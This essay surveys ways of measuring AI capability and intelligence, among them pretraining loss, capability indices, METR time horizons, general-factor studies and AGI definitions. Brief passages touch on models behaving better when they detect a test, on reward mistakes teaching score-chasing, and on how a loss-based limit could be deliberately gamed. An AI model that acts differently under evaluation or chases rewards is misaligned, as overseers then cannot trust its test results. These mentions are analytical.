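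This makes simple comparisons between companies unfair. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss per token is lower. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, since dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens gives both models in the example the same result. But the companies also test on different data, so for now only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

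OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that its chart does not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5 per cent longer, GPT-4o's loss would be 5 per cent higher than with the old ones. That increase, about 0.04, is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The long standstill could therefore hide some real progress. The change would not explain the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

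Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. Ord has also objected that recent models train more on code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of models that anyone can download on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts. He found that models that predicted one kind well usually predicted the others well too, which gives some reassurance about Ord's objection to testing on code.

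### The same loss with different abilities

A more basic objection is that pretraining loss is measured before developers finish training the model. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving science problems or writing code, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of this stage.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this objection in reply to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 paper on how loss falls with scale. He compared the losses of both companies' models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, a single score based on many tests. 机器之心 reports the numbers.

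| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss therefore does not even correctly rank finished models by what they can do.

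Loss is a better measure of capability when models have had similar later training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 went through the heavy training in reasoning that produced o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5 has both a lower loss and a higher score than GPT-4o. This fits Kaplan's conclusion, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

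Ivanov used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on a similar capability index from its release date and its loss, adjusted for differences in tokens. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52 per cent, with a range of 35 to 75) would have happened without any improvement in prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies' private models. If it is, prediction contributes to models' capability, but loss alone does not reflect about half of their recent progress.

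### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki also proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

Loss has some advantages for this purpose, as 机器之心 summarises them. One number reflects a wide range of abilities, and it does not hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may carry the most risk. Loss is probably a better guide than computing power, which some American laws use. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in those laws.

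But a limit based on loss gives developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite on any text that has one, however capable the model is. Kaplan mentions subtler ways to raise the loss without weakening the finished model, such as changing how training winds down or letting the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. These changes would do a company little commercial harm, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. David Manheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that someone could easily sabotage it deliberately.

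Kaplan argues that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. If companies could not improve their pretraining, they would put smaller base models through much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. A limit on loss alone would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable.

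As evidence, Anthropic released results from an automated audit of four models that had gone through the later stages of training together. The audit scored misaligned behaviour, so lower is better. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, at 2.67. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it knew it was being tested.

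OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to check. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will also improve. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two men disagree less about what loss measures than about what would happen if companies had to limit it.

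### How well do people predict text?

OpenAI's figures cover only its own models, so they do not show how humans would compare. There may be no single human level, since an engineer who had worked on the code for years would predict it much better than a lawyer would. Researchers have, however, tested how well people predict ordinary English.

In one of Shannon's experiments, a person guessed each character of a passage, which could be any of the 26 letters or a space, until they got it right. Of 102 characters, the person got 79 on the first guess and another 8 on the second. Shannon later gave people 100 characters of context and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. If all 27 characters were equally likely, it would carry about 4.75. His range is wide because the order of someone's guesses does not show how confident they were. A person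 may guess E first because they are certain of it or because it is slightly likelier than A.

Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022). In one experiment, people read part of a text from the internet and named the token they thought most likely to come next. In another, they saw two possible tokens and judged how likely each was to be the real one, which let the researchers estimate the participants' perplexity. In both experiments, people did consistently worse than even GPT-3 Ada, a small model for its time.

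Ada was too unreliable to do a person's job. It made elementary mistakes in reasoning, and its writing often lost coherence. Machines had therefore surpassed people at predicting text well before they could do most of what people do with text.

Part of the explanation may be that people had never practised this task, while models had been trained to do little else. Web pages are also full of names, dates, stock phrases and odd formatting, so a model trained on millions of them will have an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. In conversation, a person tries to say something true or useful, which is a different skill from guessing what a stranger typed.

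Pachocki can still use loss to compare one model with the next, because he does not rely on a human level. But we can't use falling loss to support a forecast that machines will surpass humans, because models had already crossed the human level on that scale by 2022 and the forecast had not come true.

### Counting correct answers instead

Text that a model predicts well can also be false. If 70 per cent of web pages on some subject repeat the same myth, the best predictor of those pages will give the myth a probability of 70 per cent. A model that gave high probability only to true statements would have a higher loss on those pages.

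*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, a paper from April 2026, proposes a measure that counts a system's independent correct outputs. Giving the same right answer a thousand times should therefore not make a system look a thousand times more intelligent. This would avoid one of the problems with adding up bits of optimisation, which is that it rewards repetition.

Any such count depends heavily on what "independent" means. A calculator that can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 can produce a million correct sums. We could count these as a million independent outputs, because each question is different, or as one, because a single short rule produces them all. On the first view, a calculator that handles longer numbers is far more intelligent, but most people don't use the word that way.

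One could object that a measure like this merely redefines intelligence. By Carnap's standards, a redefinition is acceptable if it is exact and useful enough to justify departing from everyday usage. But someone who redefines a word can't keep the conclusions that depended on its old meaning. Even if machines can give more correct answers than people, they may not surpass people in what psychologists, or the public, have meant by intelligence.

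## Where do machines stand on scales built from human abilities?

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, helps with all of them. Psychologists who speak of general intelligence usually mean this shared ability, not just getting many questions right.

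### The general factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis is a way of finding a few hidden quantities that would explain such correlations. Suppose each score depends partly on a general factor, *g*, and partly on something unique to the test. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.7 with *g*, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other will be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and *g* will account for 49 per cent of the variation in scores on each test. In real human data, *g* accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

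Correlations between test scores do not prove that the brain contains a single general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical pattern from the theory that one cause produces it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation: every test draws on many small mental processes, and different tests share some of them. If a mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 50, two tests will share about 25, which is enough for a correlation of 0.5 without any general ability.

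The factor also describes differences within a population, so finding one among people is no reason to expect one among machines. Among chess programs, calculators and translation programs, each would do well at one task and fail at the others, so the correlations would be negative. Language models could show positive correlations for reasons that have little to do with a shared ability. Krakauer points out that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, that models learn from overlapping text, and that developers optimise them for well-known tests.

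Researchers have found a general factor in mice, dogs and orangutans, so its presence is not a sign of great ability. AGI usually means a level of ability, but a population of very weak systems could have general intelligence in the psychologists' sense.

### Looking for the factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They compared the models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and the results were very similar when they removed fewer near-copies. Bigger models did better, with diminishing returns. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), size explained only about 25 per cent of the differences in the general factor.

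*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a stronger factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on 10 tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. However, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor could underlie all three.

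Krakauer's figure is the highest, with one component accounting for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models with complete results on five tests. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation. The figure is high partly because there were so few tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.47, the best total captures 58 per cent of the variation in five tests but only 52 per cent in ten. The comparable human figure is therefore closer to 58 per cent than 45.

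Another part comes from the passage of time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. This reduced the component's share from 90 to 77 per cent. Models that did well for their date on one test therefore still tended to do well for their date on the others, which is better evidence of something general than the raw figure.

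Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, its share of the variance was 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among models from the next six months, and 64 per cent after that, when reasoning models arrived. But these groups contained only eight, seven and four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even random scores would give a fairly strong first component. Krakauer accepts that the small samples make the conclusions provisional.

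Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor in language models is intelligence or achievement. A model may do well on every test because it has read widely, much as a diligent pupil may do well in every subject. This is Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it, and correlations between scores can't show which of the two the factor reflects. They also can't show where people would rank, because a factor score only compares models with one another.

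### The well-educated adult

Definitions of AGI often compare machines with people. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems against skilled adults. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one beats everyone. Systems that only match or slightly exceed an unskilled person are Emerging. Morris and colleagues grade breadth separately, so a chess program can be Superhuman but narrow. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI, although these were already Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays.

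Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Morris and colleagues described what a good set of tests would need but did not provide one. Percentiles also cannot measure how far a machine surpasses the best person, so a machine that is slightly better and one that is vastly better are both placed at the Superhuman level.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) call a system AGI if it matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they provide tests for this. They decide which abilities to test using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analysis. The theory has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests for each,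 and gave each ability a maximum of 10 points.

GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so we can't infer from its score how the models of late 2026 would do.

The total score can mislead, because the definition requires an adult's level in every ability. A system with 10 points for each of nine abilities and none for memory would score 90, which sounds close to AGI, but it could not remember the next day what a colleague had taught it. The equal weights are also a choice, since the psychologists' theory does not imply that hearing matters exactly as much as mathematics.

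### A contested concept

Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about what AI can do will not end the disagreement over AGI. The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who noticed that people go on arguing about the proper use of some words in politics, art and morality even when they agree on the facts. Such words both describe and praise a thing. "Intelligence" shares several of these features, so people who value different abilities will apply it differently.

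Aguilera Briones takes the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and checks it against five kinds of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the set is broad enough |
| Human work that AI could replace | Undecided without data on jobs |
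| Level of performance and breadth (Morris and colleagues) | No, only Emerging |
| Profile of abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, because of memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | No |

A sixth position is to withhold a verdict, on the grounds that no shared definition is possible or even desirable. Aguilera Briones also finds an ambiguity in the claim itself. The claim uses the well-educated adult as its standard but requires success only on many separate tasks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require success across the whole profile.

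The "no" verdict for learning efficiency has lost its basis. It relied on low scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025, and leading models have since solved almost all of them. Evidence can therefore change the verdict under a fixed definition, but it can't determine which definition to use, so that part of the argument still holds.

A natural reply is to report a machine's profile of scores across abilities rather than decide whether it is AGI. Two people who disagree about whether GPT-5 was AGI can still agree that it scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories. Krakauer similarly suggests speaking of dimensions of intelligence, so that people, animals and machines can each have their own combination of abilities. Aguilera Briones counts it in the profile's favour that psychologists chose its abilities before the dispute about AI began, so a developer can't quietly drop the ones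 its model lacks.

But someone still has to decide how to adapt each test. In the digit span test, for example, a person hears a string of digits and repeats it from memory. A language model can have the whole string in front of it while it answers, so a test that measures memory in people may measure hardly anything in models. Aguilera Briones points out that a century of human testing can't show that a test measures the same thing in machines. The profile therefore replaces one large disagreement with several smaller ones. This helps anyone who wants to describe a system, but it is less useful to a court or regulator that has to answer yes or no, because they would need a pass mark.

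### Points on a capability index

A capability index goes the other way and combines many tests into one number. Its builders use item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare pupils who had answered different questions. The method gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and looks for the values that best fit the results. In a simple version,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

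where *p* is the share of the test that the model gets right. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half the answers right. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty gets 73 per cent and a model twenty points above gets 88 per cent. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this makes it possible to estimate a model's capability from any subset of the tests, so old and new models can share a scale even if they never took the same ones.

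The best-known index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is one-twentieth of the difference between them. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, and reports that the best score has risen 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures.

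Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's estimate that its best models gained 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that by November 2026 the pace was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

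Saying that the pace has doubled also assumes that the index is an interval scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is one. In the formula above, each ten-point increase multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.7, so the points have a consistent meaning in terms of test results. But if we stretched the upper half of the scale and changed the curve to match, the formula would fit the results just as well, and the recent acceleration would look bigger.

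### Hours of human work

METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the human time, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

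The curve has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *t* is the human time in minutes. Suppose that α is 3 and β is 0.6 for some agent. The right-hand side is zero when log₂ *t* is 5, so the agent's 50 per cent horizon is 32 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon is only about 6.5 minutes.

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that METR's updated figures in November put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. He also reports that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

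The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent works on its own, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent with a one-week horizon cannot necessarily do half of what a professional does in a week. The people METR times are new to each project, so they are slower than an experienced employee would be, and the tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems could be divided among many people.

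Estimates for the best models have been very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range is wide because the model could do most of the tasks, which left few long ones to test its limits. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had increased the number of tasks to 228, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

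The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if the group METR timed differed from a representative group as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error alone could put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow.

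METR counts only the times of people who succeeded, but people often fail too. Accounting for their failures raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. An agent that succeeds at half of all week-long tasks may do better or worse than a typical expert, depending on how often experts fail at them.

Hours form a ratio scale, but an agent with twice the time horizon need not be twice as capable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

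Horizons from real work are much shorter than those from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the two using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs inside their own companies. Naam estimates that benchmark results imply an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Some of the gap comes from comparing different models. For the same models, Naam finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

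Requiring 80 per cent success also makes the agents look weaker than requiring 50 per cent would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That would put their 50 per cent horizon at OpenAI nearer two hours than 12 minutes. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

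### The record against people

Machines now outperform individual people on examinations. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions, written by specialists in many disciplines, that leading models of the time got wrong. This selection partly explains why Phan and colleagues reported a best score of only 8 per cent in January 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Hardly anyone could come close to that score alone, since nobody is a specialist in so many subjects. A team with the right expert for every question might still do better.

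TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn introduced in October 2026, tests a skill closer to scientific judgement. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, participants design experiments and draw conclusions. The same coding agent runs everyone's experiments, so programming skill doesn't affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This is a demanding comparison, because the best attempts could each have come from a different expert. Models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months, so on that trend they would have matched the best human attempts around June 2026.

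In mathematics, machines can be compared with everyone who has ever worked on a problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which the LessWrong user djbinder published in December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. The count covers all solutions during a wave of AI results, so it measures the change in pace rather than the work of any one system. Counterexamples, which a computer can search for, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

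People still do better than models at some tasks that require judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm.

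Models choose experiments better than experts but can't design a useful evaluation, possibly because TasteVal gives the participant a question and measures how much computing power it takes to answer it, while someone designing an evaluation first has to work out which question is worth asking. METR's staff also had to judge the results by their own standards, because no automatic score existed.

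## Do the measures agree about the same system?

Most disputes over how intelligent a system is involve systems too complicated to score exactly. A combination lock with three dials numbered 0 to 9 is simple enough that we can calculate nearly everything. It has 1,000 possible codes, and only the code 427 opens it.

System A starts at 000 and tries every code in order. It needs 500.5 tries on average over all the codes the lock might have had. System B turns one dial at a time until it detects the click that marks the right digit. It needs 5.5 tries per dial on average, or 16.5 in all. System C has the code 427 built in and needs one try.

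### One lock, six scores

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 9.97 bits | 9.97 bits | 9.97 bits |
| Optimisation power per try | 0.02 bits | 0.60 bits | 9.97 bits |
| *K*, the advantage over blind search | 0.30 | 1.78 | 3 |
| Share of 1,000 different locks opened, with unlimited time | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Average prize over those locks, if each try shrinks it by 1% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.001 |
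| Bits learned per try | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0 |

All three systems have the same optimisation power because they all end up with an open lock, which a random code would achieve one time in 1,000. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complained that such a score depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent got there. The commenter imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits.

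C ranks first when we divide by the number of tries, and also on *K*, the base-ten logarithm of how many times fewer tries a system needs than random guessing. Yet C did the least work, because somebody else found the code and built it in. If we instead measured how much optimisation went into making the system, as Yudkowsky also suggests, we would credit C's 9.97 bits to that person.

The next two rows use 1,000 locks, each with a different code. With unlimited time, A and B open them all and C opens only its own. If the prize starts at 1 and shrinks by 1 per cent with every try, speed matters too, and B scores far higher than A or C.

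In the last row, A and B begin without the code and end with it, so each learns 9.97 bits, while C learns nothing. Under Chollet's full formula, A and B also score zero if the test is to open the same lock again after practice, because the simplest rule that fits the practice ("dial 427") passes the test. The practice would not make them better at opening the next lock, so in a sense neither has learned anything about locks.

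### Four real systems

The table below applies the same measures to natural selection, a chess engine such as Deep Blue, a language model that was pretrained but not trained with reinforcement learning, and a human adult. The last column shows the choice that most affects each result.

| Measure | Natural selection | Chess engine | Language model | Human | Deciding choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
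| Order, counted as functional information | Very high | High for winning games | Depends what the text is for | High | The purpose |
| Optimisation power | Very high | High at chess, zero elsewhere | Unclear, as it has no obvious goal | High in many areas | The baseline |
| Universal intelligence | Does not clearly apply | Very low | Unknown | Unknown | The reference machine |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Low, if every failed mutation is experience | Zero | High or low | High | What counts as prior knowledge |
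| Prediction of text | Does not apply | Does not apply | Better than people | Worse than a small model | The test text |
| Scales based on human abilities | Does not apply | Superhuman but narrow | Rarely tested at this stage | Sets the standard | The set of tasks |

Nobody can compute universal intelligence or Chollet's formula for any of the four systems, so those verdicts come from reasoning about the definitions. The first two measures have exact values only in small cases like the lock, and rough estimates elsewhere. Only the last two measures regularly produce numbers for real systems, and they don't apply to natural selection.

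Natural selection scores highest when we count results and ignore the resources used to produce them. The estimate for a living *E. coli* was 46 million bits, but Kurzweil, who counted time as a resource, rated natural selection's intelligence only just above zero.

The measures also differ widely on the chess engine. Suppose that beating a strong opponent takes 40 moves, and that only one of the 30 legal moves is good enough each time. Random play would then win once in 30^40 games, so the engine scores 196 bits of optimisation power per win. But Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

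Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the best one. A learner that remembers the last two rounds ranks higher, because it can discover that alternating between "up" and "down" brings rewards. One that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. It will climb a playground slide, which brings no reward, to get the reward for sliding down. Legg and Hutter could not place humans in this ranking. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

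Another of their examples shows that judging results and judging decisions can give opposite verdicts on a single choice. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". An intelligent player learns this pattern and keeps answering "Yes", but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth note. A player too dim to notice the pattern may say "No" to that note and survive. The dim player then scores higher on optimisation power because the outcome is better, while the player who learned the pattern scores higher on universal intelligence, which averages over all the environments the player might have been in.

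Machines have overtaken people at predicting text. In 2007 Legg and Hutter reported that the best compression programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English and people needed about 1. By 2022 even a small language model predicted text better than people did.

### How much the choices matter

We can see the effect of the choices in the last column by changing them for the lock.

The choice of reference machine has the largest effect. Suppose we describe the 1,000 locks in a language that makes C's lock 20 bits simpler than any other. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, that lock then counts about a million times as much as each of the others, or 99.9 per cent of the total. C's average prize rises from 0.001 to 0.99, while B gets 0.85 and A gets 0.01. C moves from last to first, although the systems and locks are the same as before.

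Changing the set of tasks can rank A first. If half of the locks make no click, B opens only the other half, but A still opens them all. The ranking also depends on the purpose. An owner who wants to know whether a second code also opens the lock can find out only by continuing A's method to 999.

If the owner would have opened the lock anyway, all three systems have zero optimisation power. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called finding the right baseline "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but to express the difference in bits we must already know how likely a taco is in each place by default, which is close to what we were trying to measure.

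C's code clearly counts as prior knowledge, but B also starts with useful knowledge of what a click means. Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, can learn the same tasks and aim for the same level of skill. That would rule out comparing C with the others, and perhaps B with A.

The choice of test text seems to matter least, since Ivanov's estimate of the amount of progress that loss does not measure hardly changed with the kind of text he used.

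These choices also matter less for versatile systems, so the measures disagree most about systems that are good at only one thing. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would barely change the scores of highly intelligent machines. We can test this by adding a System D, which tries 427 first, then listens for clicks, and goes through every code in order if it hears none. D averages 0.84 when all the locks count equally, just behind B, and 0.99 when C's lock has nearly all the weight, level with C. Given enough time, it also opens every silent lock.

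### One thing or several?

The measures disagree because they assess different things, such as how good the result was, how quickly it came, how widely the method works and how much the system learned. They could also disagree if each were a poor instrument for the same underlying quantity, as early thermometers were for temperature. The lock example counts against this, because we know exactly what all three systems do, so measurement error can't explain why the scores rank them differently.

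But measures that differ in principle can still rise and fall together, as people's scores on different mental tests do. There is some evidence of this among language models. Ivanov found that loss and release date together account for 90 per cent of the variation in capability index scores among his 19 reasoning models. The measures also show progress accelerating, but at different times and by different amounts. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, while Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's losses to February 2026.

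The agreement is weaker for individual models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives figures for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. In only three of the six possible pairs does the model with the lower loss have the higher capability index. Six pairs from one company are too few to generalise from.

Researchers often interpret such evidence according to what they already believe about intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity that every system has to some degree, from pluralists, who think there are many capacities that cannot be ranked on a common scale. When larger models improve on many tests at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at the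 tests they chose.

Pluralists often take their examples from animals. Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far they have walked and in which direction. This works well on bare ground, but in a forest it would be much worse than using landmarks. A realist can reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, finding a route, by different methods. Pluralists answer that "finding a route" is the observer's description and that an ant and a person face different problems.

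We could compare A with B once we had specified the locks and the time allowed, so the strongest pluralists seem to go too far when they conclude that comparing the intelligence of different systems is meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. It would then be more useful to ask how efficient or inventive a system is, or how dangerous it is to others. They also describe a middle position, in which someone believes intelligence is a single capacity but tests each ability separately because no universal test is feasible yet.

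Aguilera Briones is closer to the pluralists, and describes the levels of AGI, the profile of human abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency as "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. Carnap similarly thought that no broader concept could cover both meanings of probability. Chen accepts Carnap's method but still wants a single definition of intelligence, so that "more intelligent" means the same thing whether we compare two people or a person with a machine. On present evidence, however, the measures track several things. Some of them track their own quantity well, and look like bad measures mainly when we expect them all to track the same one.

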